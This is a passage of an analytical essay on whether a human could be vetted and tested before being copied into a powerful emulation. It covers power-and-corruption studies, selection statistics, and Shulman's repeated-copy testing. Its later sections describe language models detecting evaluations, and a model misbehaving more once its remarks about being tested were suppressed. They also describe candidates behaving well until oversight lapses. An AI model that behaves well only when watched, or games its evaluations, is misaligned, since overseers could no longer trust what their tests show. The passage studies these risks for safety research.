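Other research gives more reason for hope about character. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, studied moral identity, roughly how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a weak one acted more selfishly. The researchers attributed this to feeling powerful making the first group more alert to moral questions and the second group less so.

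This seems to contradict the Swiss result, but this study looked at moral identity and feeling powerful, while the Swiss study looked at honesty-humility and control over someone else's money. Bendahan and colleagues complain that participants in many earlier experiments only imagined having power and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Even if moral identity does protect people, a panel would still need to measure it in candidates who badly want to pass, and a questionnaire would probably be as easy to fake as an integrity test.

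The largest review of research on power partly supports the idea that power brings out a person's existing character. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 813 samples, totalling 269,534 participants, and found that power is associated with less inhibited behaviour. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that this behaviour includes helping others and speaking up as well as aggression and sexual harassment. He advises companies to choose the right people for powerful jobs or train them well.

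If Sabey is right, vetting for character is worthwhile, because a good person would do more good with more power. But more power would also magnify faults that had been too small to notice. For example, a manager who likes to have the last word may be a minor nuisance in an office of ten people, but an emulation with the same habit might never let anyone overrule it.

Power may also magnify the effect of whatever a person is thinking. In experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people first thought of reasons either for or against cheating. Power then increased cheating in the first group and reduced it in the second. *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2010) likewise found that power affected how much leaders' beliefs and outside cues influenced them, rather than making them selfish in itself. Vetting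 might reveal settled beliefs, but a panel could not learn from an interview what an emulation would be thinking on the day it made an irreversible decision.

There is also some evidence that power changes how people reason about right and wrong. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders with power over more followers showed less principled moral reasoning, and that those with more power to enforce their will acted more selfishly. A candidate's thoughtful answers to moral questions in an interview might therefore be a poor guide to how she would reason in power.

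On average, power seems to go with worse conduct. Zhang and Wei (2023), in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved more ethically. People can lose that respect by behaving badly, but an emulation that nobody could remove would not depend on it.

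### What happens when people are watched

A few studies directly address what might happen when oversight ends. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) found that powerful leaders acted less selfishly if they had to answer for their decisions. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. If this holds outside the laboratory, supervision may explain more of a powerful official's good record than of a junior clerk's.

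*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from experiments that gave people power or made them feel powerful. Overall, power made no clear difference to how helpful people were. But powerful people were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than powerless people when others could see what they did, and 0.37 standard deviations less helpful when nobody could, although the second difference could be due to chance.

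Only 10 of the results came from visible behaviour and 13 from hidden behaviour, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the contrast may be exaggerated. If the contrast is real, it is a problem for a vetting panel, because the obvious candidates would be people who had already held high office and used it generously, and the panel would know about their generosity because it was visible.

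Supervision can also make people behave worse. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, studied leaders and their subordinates in real organisations and found that leaders who feared losing power were more self-serving, especially in competitive workplaces. Someone secure in their position might therefore behave better in some respects. This is a point in favour of an emulation that nobody could remove, but relying on that point would be reckless, because removal is also how people stop a leader who turns out badly.

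### Decisions that no rule covers

Even if Anna's conscience is very strong and power does not weaken it, her record might reveal little about how she would decide questions that no employee faces. For example, she might have to decide whether to forcibly disarm two countries that are about to go to war, or whether to allow something that most people want but that she believes will ruin their grandchildren. A missile officer who follows every procedure has shown self-control and attention to detail, but those traits don't determine how the officer would decide such questions.

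Even the Swiss students had more guidance than an emulation would. They had seen a poll in which almost everyone rejected the greedy option, so a leader who took it knew she was breaking a shared rule. Someone deciding how the world should be run would find no such agreement. She could do great harm while believing she was doing right, as some spies with divided loyalties probably did.

She might also fail to understand the results of her own decisions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that if many good people each carry out one small step of a huge computation that none of them understands, their goodness does not make the result good. A well-meaning emulation that relied on thousands of copies or on other software could have the same problem.

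### Yudkowsky's two names

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that he would trust some people with unchecked power. He was criticising a plan for building safe AI by Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field. Yudkowsky observed that a machine that imitated a particular human exactly would be as safe as that human. He added in parentheses that if the human were Christiano or Carl Shulman, he would call them "reasonably aligned", meaning roughly that their aims fitted well enough with what is good for everyone else. He was "pretty much okay with somebody giving them the keys to the universe", and expected them to hand the keys back later.

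Yudkowsky's remark was about two people he named, not humans in general, and he expected the power to be temporary. He also doubted that anyone could build the imitation. He thought it was very demanding to require that a copy remain a good person under strange conditions, and worried that even slight inaccuracies might remove the safety that exact copying would provide. Christiano replied that perfect imitation was not plausible and that his plan did not depend on it.

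Some readers find Yudkowsky's judgment obvious, while others think him far too trusting and cite Lord Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The experiments partly support the sceptics, but the results are averages. Of 67 Swiss leaders who gained power after rejecting the greedy option, 13 never took it, so some people do resist temptation, at least when the gain is only $3. Yudkowsky needs a way to recognise such people in advance, and the honesty questionnaire helped little with this.

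*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, objects more fundamentally that having human desires is very different from being aligned with other people's desires. Joseph Stalin had human values in the sense that he wanted things humans want, but that did not help the people he ruled. The essay argues that a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest at all, a standard that even very good parents don't meet. It concludes that no copy of a human should have superhuman abilities unless an even more capable and well-aligned AI is there to enforce the law.

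This argument refutes the assumption that a human copy must be safe because it is human, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky. The essay cites locks and law enforcement as evidence that humans are not aligned, but a town needs locks even if only a few of its residents steal. It also cites the record of autocrats, though it concedes that they may be a biased sample. Most of them fought for power, and a panel could refuse anyone who seemed to want it. A self-interested ruler can also rule well if what he wants for himself takes few resources to provide.

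The essay anticipates that last reply, arguing that virtual palaces probably would not satisfy a virtual dictator because people also want security, admiration and the ability to make others live as they think best. The wish to control how others live is the most worrying in a candidate of good character, and the essay warns that even a very moral person could become a meddling autocrat.

Giving up power would be a hard test, because nobody could enforce a promise to do it. According to the essay, dictators rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. An emulation might have a nobler reason to delay, such as a war that only it could prevent, and then another such reason might arise. Some leaders have stepped down when they could probably have stayed. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, though Congress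 and many rivals would have opposed him if he had tried to keep either. A candidate's sincere promise is also weak evidence, because four in five of the Swiss leaders who gained power did what they had just said a responsible leader would not do.

One reader of the essay suggested that engineers could edit and monitor the copy to make it better aligned, but admitted that this would amount to enslaving and experimenting on something like a human. Editing would also undermine the vetting, because if engineers removed the copy's envy or desire for status, it would no longer be the person the panel had assessed.

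### What a friend knows

Yudkowsky did not list his evidence for trusting these two people. Someone in his position could draw on years of reading a person's work, arguing with them and hearing about them from others. In some respects this is better evidence than a security clearance investigation, which mostly finds arrests and debts. A friend sees whether someone admits embarrassing mistakes, keeps promises that have become inconvenient, or is kind to people who can do nothing in return. A friend who has discussed hard moral questions with a candidate also has some idea of how they think when no rule applies, which is where official records are least informative.

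A friend mostly sees people when they know he is there, and wanting his good opinion gives them a reason to behave well. He has never seen them with vast power. He probably chose them as friends partly because they share his outlook, so he may mistake their agreement with him for wisdom. Trust can also blind people who know someone well, as the FBI's trust in Robert Hanssen showed.

Nobody knows how accurately people can judge whether someone they know could be trusted with great power. Experiments on spotting lies do not help, because they used strangers. To find out, researchers would have to record many such judgments, then see how the people who gained power behaved. Even then, laws and rivals would have constrained most of those people, so the results might not apply to unchecked power.

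Confidence based on personal acquaintance is also hard to pass on to others. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for his confidence, but a panel that had never met Christiano or Shulman would have to decide how far to trust his judgment of character. It could ask other people who know the candidates, including some who dislike them or disagree with them. Their answers would be useful, but they would all describe people who had never held unchecked power.

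## How much evidence would it take to certify one person?

A panel choosing one person to copy could reject anyone it had the slightest doubt about, which few employers can do. Commanders in the nuclear forces who did the same would soon have nobody left to guard the weapons. The panel needs only one person, so it could wrongly reject 99.9% of the good candidates in a large country and still have more than enough left.

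The panel could therefore tolerate many false positives. It could turn down Ruth, the radar engineer, over credit card debts that she repaid years ago. Refusing her a clearance for that would be harsh, because she would lose a job, but nobody has a claim to be copied into a powerful AI. The panel could set every test to its most sensitive level, spend years investigating each finalist and let any member veto a candidate. One of the main objections to screening staff with a polygraph, that it flags well over a thousand loyal people to catch eight spies, would hardly matter here.

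Severe cut-offs have some drawbacks. A panel that rejected everyone with a debt, a psychiatric record or an arrest would lose many people who have been poor, ill or in trouble, and some of those it kept would never have had their principles tested. More importantly, strictness helps only if the tests can tell good candidates from bad ones. Three calculations illustrate how much it might help the panel, though some of the figures come from other settings and the rest are guesses.

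Suppose the panel wants the risk of betrayal to be below one in a million. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths.

### The top scorer among a million

Suppose a million people take an integrity test and the panel picks the highest scorer. Suppose also that scores and real conduct both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Distance from the average is measured in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation, and only one in 740 is more than three above the average.

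*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for how far above average the best of *n* people should score (ln is the natural logarithm):

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For a million people, this comes to about 4.87 standard deviations. To predict the winner's conduct, the panel multiplies that by the test's validity. With 0.15, one of the lower estimates for integrity tests, the result is:

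0.15 × 4.87 ≈ 0.73

The best scorer in a million should therefore behave only 0.73 standard deviations better than average, and nearly a quarter of the people who took the test would behave better than that. The top scorer could also be much worse than expected, because most of the variation in conduct is unrelated to the score. That remaining variation has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.15²), or about 0.99, so there is a 23% chance that the top scorer's conduct is below average.

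| Validity of the test | Winner's expected conduct, in standard deviations above average | Chance that it is below average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 0.31 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.70 | 3.4 | just under one in a million |

The figure of 0.31 is the 2022 re-estimate of validity for job performance. If petty misconduct is a poor guide to grave betrayal, an integrity test might have a validity of only 0.03 for predicting betrayal. Even structured interviews have a validity well below 0.70 for ordinary job performance.

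Testing more people would not help much. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected top score among ten billion people, more than are alive, at 6.45 standard deviations above the mean. If the test had a validity of 0.15, that top scorer would still have a 16% chance of below-average conduct. A better test would help far more. The top scorer among 100 people on a test with a validity of 0.31 would be expected to behave slightly better (0.78 standard deviations above average) than the top scorer among a million on a test with a validity of 0.15.

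Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they depend on a test working as well for extreme scores as for ordinary ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines very strong selection on an imperfect measure, treating each score as the true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores still indicate higher quality, though increasingly weakly. If a few errors are enormous, the highest scores come mostly from people whose scores contain huge errors, and choosing the top scorer can be useless or even harmful.

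For errors of the second kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, choosing one person in a million would require a correlation within about half a trillionth of 1.

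*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if large errors are rare enough and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, then demanding ever higher scores produces ever higher quality on average. Ordinary carelessness or a bad night's sleep probably causes harmless errors of this kind. Cheating can cause very large errors, because a dishonest person who knows the right answers may get a perfect score.

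### Passing ten tests

The panel could give each candidate many tests instead of one. Suppose 30% of candidates would abuse the power, and each test catches 80% of them but fails 16% of the good candidates. The last two figures come from the sensitive polygraph setting in the National Research Council's example.

The odds that a candidate is an abuser start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. An abuser has a 0.2 chance of passing a test and a good candidate has a 0.84 chance, so by Bayes' rule each pass multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.24. After ten passes, the odds are about one in four million.

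This is an impressive result from ten mediocre tests. Only 17% of the good candidates would pass all ten, which would be too few for most employers, but the panel needs only one person and would still have plenty of choice.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an abuser who has passed nine is no more likely than any other abuser to pass the tenth. Suppose instead that 5% of the would-be abusers are indistinguishable from good candidates on every test. They make up 1.5% of all candidates, and they pass as often as good candidates do. However many tests the panel adds, the risk cannot fall below:

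0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.70) ≈ 2.1%

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if 5% of abusers are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.000025% | 2.1% |

The last five tests barely reduce the risk beyond what the first three achieve. To get the risk below one in a million, the panel would need to know that fewer than about one in 430,000 would-be abusers are undetectable.

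Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes he would use power well could pass every test as easily as a good candidate, without any skill at deception.

Software engineers face a similar problem when they have separate teams write versions of a critical program, hoping that the versions will not all fail at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this improves reliability much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, some people are probably hard for every examiner to read, so an abuser who has fooled a psychologist is more likely than other abusers to fool an investigator.

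Agreement between tests can even become a reason for doubt. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which every witness picks the same suspect. They assumed an even chance that the suspect was guilty, and a 1% chance that something about the line-up, such as a suspect who stood out, would lead nearly every witness to pick him whether or not he was guilty. With those figures, no number of unanimous witnesses could make his guilt 95% certain. Even if one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence of guilt than three.

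Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. People's memories are so unreliable that a fair line-up should produce some disagreement among witnesses. Psychological tests are unreliable too, so a panel should expect even an excellent candidate to do badly on one or two.

### Three million temptations

A panel might prefer to rely on a candidate's actual behavior. If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each independent trial, the probability that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of its chance per trial is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared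 in their trials.

A candidate would need a clean record over three million trials to show that her chance of failing a trial is below one in a million. If she resisted one serious temptation every day from the age of 20 to 60, she would complete about 14,600 trials, which would put the upper limit at about one in 4,900. At that rate, it would take about 8,200 years to reach one in a million.

That limit applies to a single temptation, but the panel cares about everything the copy will ever do. At a failure rate of one in 4,900, a copy that met 1,000 similar temptations would have nearly a one-in-five chance of giving in at least once.

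A clean record is also only as good as the checks behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a drug reported as harmless to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Robert Hanssen's FBI record appeared clean for two decades because hardly anyone checked him.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from another direction. They ask what someone with no other information should expect from a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will last for a further time *t* is:

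*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Someone who has gone 30 years without a failure would have an even chance of going another 30. Their chance of failing would stay below one in a million for only the next 16 minutes.

This is unfair to people in one respect, because we already know a lot about how humans behave. Someone who has been honest for 30 years seldom turns criminal in the 31st. Littlewood and Strigini allow for such prior knowledge, but they show that it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. If engineers can test a system for only 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will run for a million, they must already be almost that confident before testing starts. For a template, that prior confidence would have to come from many earlier cases of people who held truly unchecked power, and history offers few.

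The panel could not rely on its method's track record either. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the same paper puts the chance that it will work next time at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successful templates, the chance for the eleventh would be 11/12. Nobody has chosen a first template, so *n* is zero and the formula gives one-half, which simply expresses ignorance.

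The rule of three also requires independent trials, but human failures tend to cluster. A man who is happily married and solvent may resist every temptation for years, then give in repeatedly after a divorce. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models failures using the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose someone would give in on 1% of days overall, but in spells that last 1,000 days on average. In this model, he has an 85% chance of getting through 40 years without failing. If his failures were independent, the chance would be practically zero. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

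Aviation has a partial solution. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that it is enough to have confidence in a small fleet of a new type of aircraft for the first six months or so, and then to use that experience to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. Nobody needs to show in advance that the aircraft will be safe for its whole working life. Employers do much the same when they promote people gradually. This works because an airline can ground an aircraft and an employer can dismiss a manager. It would stop working once an emulation had power that nobody could check, because nobody could then refuse to renew its certificate.

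When officials can't prove that a standard has been met, they may be tempted to accept something easier to show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall criticizing regulators for doing this when certifying aircraft software, a criticism some people called a caricature. They think it would be more honest to set a weaker requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk. A panel vetting candidates could likewise say that it had chosen the best person it could find and that the risk might be 2%. People could then argue about whether 2% was acceptable, which they couldn't do if the panel announced only that the candidate had passed every test.

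### Who comes forward

All of these calculations depend on who applies. Two studies of students show that dishonest people may be either more or less attracted to positions of trust.

For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Higher numbers earned more money. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but 34% reported totals that only 1% of honest people would reach. Students who appeared to cheat were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want one.

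To check whether the dice game was related to real corruption, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses. In an earlier study, Hanna and another researcher had arranged surprise visits to the nurses' health centres to record who was absent without a valid reason. Nurses with above-average dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The difference is small, but there is little other evidence that a short test can predict misconduct that wasn't self-reported.

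In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science to guess the result of a die roll 40 times, and let them report each guess after seeing the result. An honest student should be right about seven times. From the number of correct guesses, the researchers estimated how often each student cheated:

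6/5 × (correct guesses ÷ 40 − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have a cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others. About one student in six hardly cheated, and roughly one in five cheated almost every time.

The countries probably differ because of what the jobs offer. Hanna and Wang note that officials in India have more opportunities to take bribes than private employees. Danish officials have fewer opportunities, and they earn less than they could in the private sector. The Danish students who cheated cared more about pay, and their answers to questions about hypothetical salaries suggested that higher public pay would attract more dishonest people. Barfort and colleagues also cite a study of Indonesian students that found no link between bribery in a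 game and wanting a public job, so there is no general rule.

The post of template would offer enormous power and perhaps endless life, so it might attract people who want those things badly. The only direct evidence is about attitudes. In *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), 1,007 adults read a story about a scientist who copies his own brain into a computer, leaving his body limp on the floor. People with stronger Machiavellian traits, such as a liking for clever manipulation, approved more of what he did. Psychopathic traits showed no such link. Approving of a character in a story is very different from volunteering, and many readers who approved were surely not manipulative.

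The pool could be unrepresentative in other ways too. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) found that people who believed in an afterlife, or felt that their lives mattered, were less likely to approve of mind uploading. If they were also less likely to volunteer, the panel would be choosing from a group that left out many religious people.

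If self-selection doubled the share of would-be abusers from 30% to 60%, ten independent tests would still bring the risk below one in a million. But if 5% of the abusers were undetectable, the same doubling would raise the lowest achievable risk from 2% to 7%. The panel could respond by refusing volunteers and approaching people who had shown no interest. But these people would still have to agree to be copied, and those who agreed might differ from those who declined.

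### Candidates who prepare

People prepare for tests that matter to them. Hanna and Wang note that Indians may spend years and a lot of money preparing for civil service exams. Ana Montes practised polygraph tests with Cuban intelligence officers. Someone who wanted to become a powerful AI could have more help than Montes or the exam candidates, perhaps including help from a government that hoped to control the result.

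The dice game may have worked partly because it did not look like an honesty test. Direct questions about bribery predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice totals. Hanna and Wang suggest this may be because people can see what such questions are for. A candidate for copying would assume every game was a test, so the dice game would probably work less well.

Extra tests can increase the risk if would-be abusers prepare for them. Suppose again that 5% of would-be abusers escape detection, but this time because they have trained enough to pass each test 99% of the time, while good candidates still pass 84% of the time. The chance that someone who has passed every test is a would-be abuser is 3.9% after three tests, 10% after ten, and 36% after twenty. It rises because each test eliminates a larger share of the good candidates than of the trained abusers.

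In this example, a candidate who failed exactly two of the ten tests would be a much better choice, with a risk of only about one in 2,400. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly notes that a few failures while testing a program can help overcome the suspicion that a perfect record arouses. But the panel would have to keep this rule secret, because a well-trained candidate who knew about it would fail two tests on purpose.

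The panel could also draw a name by lot from the top tenth of scorers instead of choosing the highest. Suppose a million people take an integrity test and 1,000 of them have learned to get perfect marks. The top scorer is bound to be one of the 1,000, but the lottery would have only a 1% chance of picking one. However, with a validity of 0.15, the expected conduct of an honest person from the top tenth is only about 0.26 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.73 for the top scorer when nobody cheats. A lottery would be sensible in those circumstances, though a 1% risk is still 10,000 times the panel's limit.

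A search could give most weight to conduct from before anyone expected one, because that conduct is harder to stage. Someone who returned a lost wallet in 1995, for example, did not do it to impress a panel choosing a template. This advantage would last only until people knew what the panel looked for. Ambitious parents could then start building their children's records at school. Some of those children would become as kind as they had pretended to be, since habits can form character, but the panel could no longer tell from the records which ones had.

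### Who judges the candidates

Human judges add their own errors. Even senior security adjudicators, with written guidelines to follow, often disagreed with the official decisions on difficult files. A panel judging wisdom and goodness would have less guidance.

Disagreement between judges limits how accurate their judgments can be. A measure's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. If one panel member's ratings were about as reliable as supervisors' ratings of their staff, at 0.54, their validity could not exceed 0.73, even if random error were their only flaw. Averaging the ratings of five equally reliable judges would raise the reliability to about 0.85 and the limit on validity to 0.92.

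Averaging the judges' scores removes only the errors they do not share. If all five judges went to similar universities and admire the same thinkers, they may all mistake a familiar way of talking for good judgment. They would then agree closely and look very reliable. Someone from a different culture might have a better character but get lower marks from all five. A more varied panel would share fewer of these preferences but would also find it harder to agree on anyone.

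Corruption is a greater danger, because whoever controlled the choice of template might control the future. Suppose a panel has nine members, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that a majority of them are corrupt is about one in 1,100. If all nine must approve a candidate, corrupt members can push one through only if all nine are corrupt, which has a one in a billion chance. An employer would find unanimity unworkable, but a panel able to reject nearly everyone could require it. However, one stubborn member could then veto every candidate until the others accepted his favourite.

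Like the calculation for the ten tests, the one-in-a-billion figure assumes independence. But one government might appoint all nine members, or threaten their families, as the Northern Ireland bank robbers did with two managers. If there is a 1% chance that someone controls the whole panel and would use it to install an abuser, the risk is at least 1%, however good the tests are.

Choosing the panel by lot, as many courts choose juries, would make it harder for anyone to gain control of the panel in advance. The members would know less about judging character, and someone could still bribe or threaten them once their names were known. Another body could vet them first, but it would need trustworthy members too. In the nuclear forces, the chain of certification can likewise end with an official who is not certified himself, but that is tolerable because he cannot launch anything alone.

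## Could tests on the copy replace judgments about the original?

A human candidate would need more than 8,000 years to face three million temptations at one a day, but an emulation of her might get through them in two months. Engineers could save the emulation as a file, start a copy, watch what it did during a day in a staged situation, and then start again from the same file. If 10,000 copies ran at a time, each at five times human speed, three million days of testing would take 60 calendar days.

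### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, one of the two people Yudkowsky said he would trust with unchecked power, described this kind of testing in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper is mainly about how emulations would compete. An employer could save a worker at a moment of peak concentration, start a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Groups of copies that accepted this treatment, which Shulman called superorganisms, would be far more productive than emulations that wanted to go on living.

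He argued that the same technique could produce emulations "with trusted motivations". Copies from one file start with the same motives and loyalties, so what testers learn about some of them should apply to the rest. He listed three methods: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the emulation's software.

Suppose engineers have scanned Anna, the candidate with the strong conscience. One copy of her takes standard job-applicant questionnaires. Another discovers what looks like a way to read every government's secret messages, and the testers see whether she reports it or uses it. They also record her simulated neurons to check whether what she tells her supervisors matches what she is planning. Shulman does not explain how anyone would read a plan from neural activity, and nobody can do it reliably today.

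He also proposed a way to keep the copies as they were when tested. Experience could change a copy's values, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the saved file. If a job required knowledge the original lacked, a copy could learn it, and engineers would save a snapshot of that copy and make short-lived copies from it.

Shulman thought billions of such copies, all with identical values, could staff an army, a civil service and a police force. They might enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". His tests would show what a mind is loyal to, and a tyrant could use them as easily as anyone else. He hoped people would shape the first emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

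In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon described repeatedly testing someone from the same starting point, then giving them a carefully defined role. She compared the result to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She thought such a structure could make people's behaviour far more predictable, though moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

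In his working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin considers what kind of person to copy for an emulation that would police the world and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. He suggests someone with known values and extensive training in fields such as moral philosophy, programming and AI safety. This person might prepare for years and would be "copy-positive", meaning comfortable that many copies of them would exist and that engineers would often restart those copies. Turchin accepts that humans tend to abuse power and that a slightly inaccurate copy might have values that only resemble human ones. He answers the second worry by saying that engineers could test the copy and compensate for any faults.

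### What a panel would gain

Ordinary vetting cannot easily distinguish Anna from Ben, who behaves well only because he fears punishment. Testers could tell the two motives apart by running 100 copies of Ben in an office with an auditor and 100 in the same office without one. If his copies stole only when there was no auditor, the testers would know that his clean record had depended on his fear of being caught. They could then raise the stakes, from a cash drawer to a national treasury.

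They could also test how each candidate responds to power. The Swiss experimenters could offer students only a few dollars and control over three followers, but a copy could believe that she commands an army, and the testers could see whether she gives it up when her term ends. If she refuses, they could restart her from the same file and change one detail at a time until they find out why. Employers can't do this after a real betrayal, so they can't test whether a kinder manager would have prevented it.

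Another advantage is that the mind put to work could be exactly the one that passed the tests. Engineers could run Anna's saved file years after testing it, and the copy would start in the same state. Andreas Lubitz, by contrast, fell ill again after his last medical.

### Three million runs of one mind

Unless the software adds randomness, two copies that start from the same file and receive the same inputs will do the same thing, so three million such runs would amount to one trial. The testers therefore have to vary the situations, and they learn only about the kinds of situations they thought to include.

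Suppose Anna would abuse her power only if someone threatened her daughter while a trusted adviser was urging her to act in secret. If one staged situation in ten million combines the threat and the urging, three million trials have only about a 26% chance of including that combination. In real life, the combination might occur in her first decade in power. The rule of three gives a limit of one in a million only if the staged situations are a fair sample of the ones she will face, and nobody knows what situations an emulation with vast power will face.

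One reply is that testers could search for Anna's weaknesses, starting with anything that made her hesitate, instead of choosing situations at random. If they found a weakness, they would know that every copy shares it. But if engineers keep repairing and retesting a mind until it passes, it may pass by luck with a flaw still in place. Suppose a flawed mind has a 1% chance of passing a set of tests by luck, and after each failure the engineers make a change that doesn't remove the flaw. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one version has passed.

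Copies of Anna would also be poor checks on one another after the tests, because they would share the same weaknesses. Shulman suggested a partial remedy when discussing treaties. Two rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies of different people, with each member able to raise the alarm independently. This would resemble the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but a panel would have to find several trustworthy people to copy.

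The testers would also need to decide what counts as passing. A copy who steals from a treasury has clearly failed, but people would disagree about one who forcibly disarms two countries to prevent a war. The tests would at least let people see the copy's decision before the original had real power, which no interview can do.

### A subject who expects a test

Anna would know before her scan that engineers planned to test her copies. Resetting a copy erases its memory of earlier tests but not what Anna knew before the scan, so every copy would wake up suspecting that it was being tested.

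A dishonest candidate could exploit this. Suppose Ben decides before his scan to behave perfectly until he has commanded an army for ten years. Every copy starts with that plan, so they can all follow it without communicating. Turchin's idea of years of preparation could make the problem worse, because a template who has studied AI safety would know how people design such tests.

AI developers already have a similar problem, because language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models came from three companies, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own.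 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which recognising a test made little difference to what models did if they reasoned before answering. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed one model's tendency to remark that it was in a test. The model then became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when researchers staged a temptation. A human who wanted power would have a clearer motive than any of these models to behave well until the tests were over.

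Inspecting the software might help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes researchers who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. That is encouraging for Shulman's proposal, but the researchers could check whether they had switched the habit off because they had created it themselves, and nobody would have such a check for Ben's secret plan.

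Testers could also try to make the staged world indistinguishable from the real one. If a copy knew there would be three million staged days and one real first day in power, it should put the chance that today is real at about one in three million. Ben might then never feel safe enough to act. But an emulation that governs a country deals with millions of people and can order scientific experiments, and staging all of that convincingly might be harder than making the emulation.

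A good candidate can also look bad if she suspects that the test is a simulation. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Similarly, Anna might launch a missile out of curiosity if she were sure it was imaginary.

### Resetting a copy that has to learn

Few adults change their values in a day, so restarting a copy every morning would probably prevent most drift, but the copy wouldn't remember the previous day's work. Suppose Anna's copy is negotiating a treaty and leaves notes for the next day's copy. If each day's notes take five minutes to read, after 96 days it will take eight hours to read them all. Shorter summaries would help, but notes that can pass on what a copy has learned can also pass on a grievance or a new belief about what is right.

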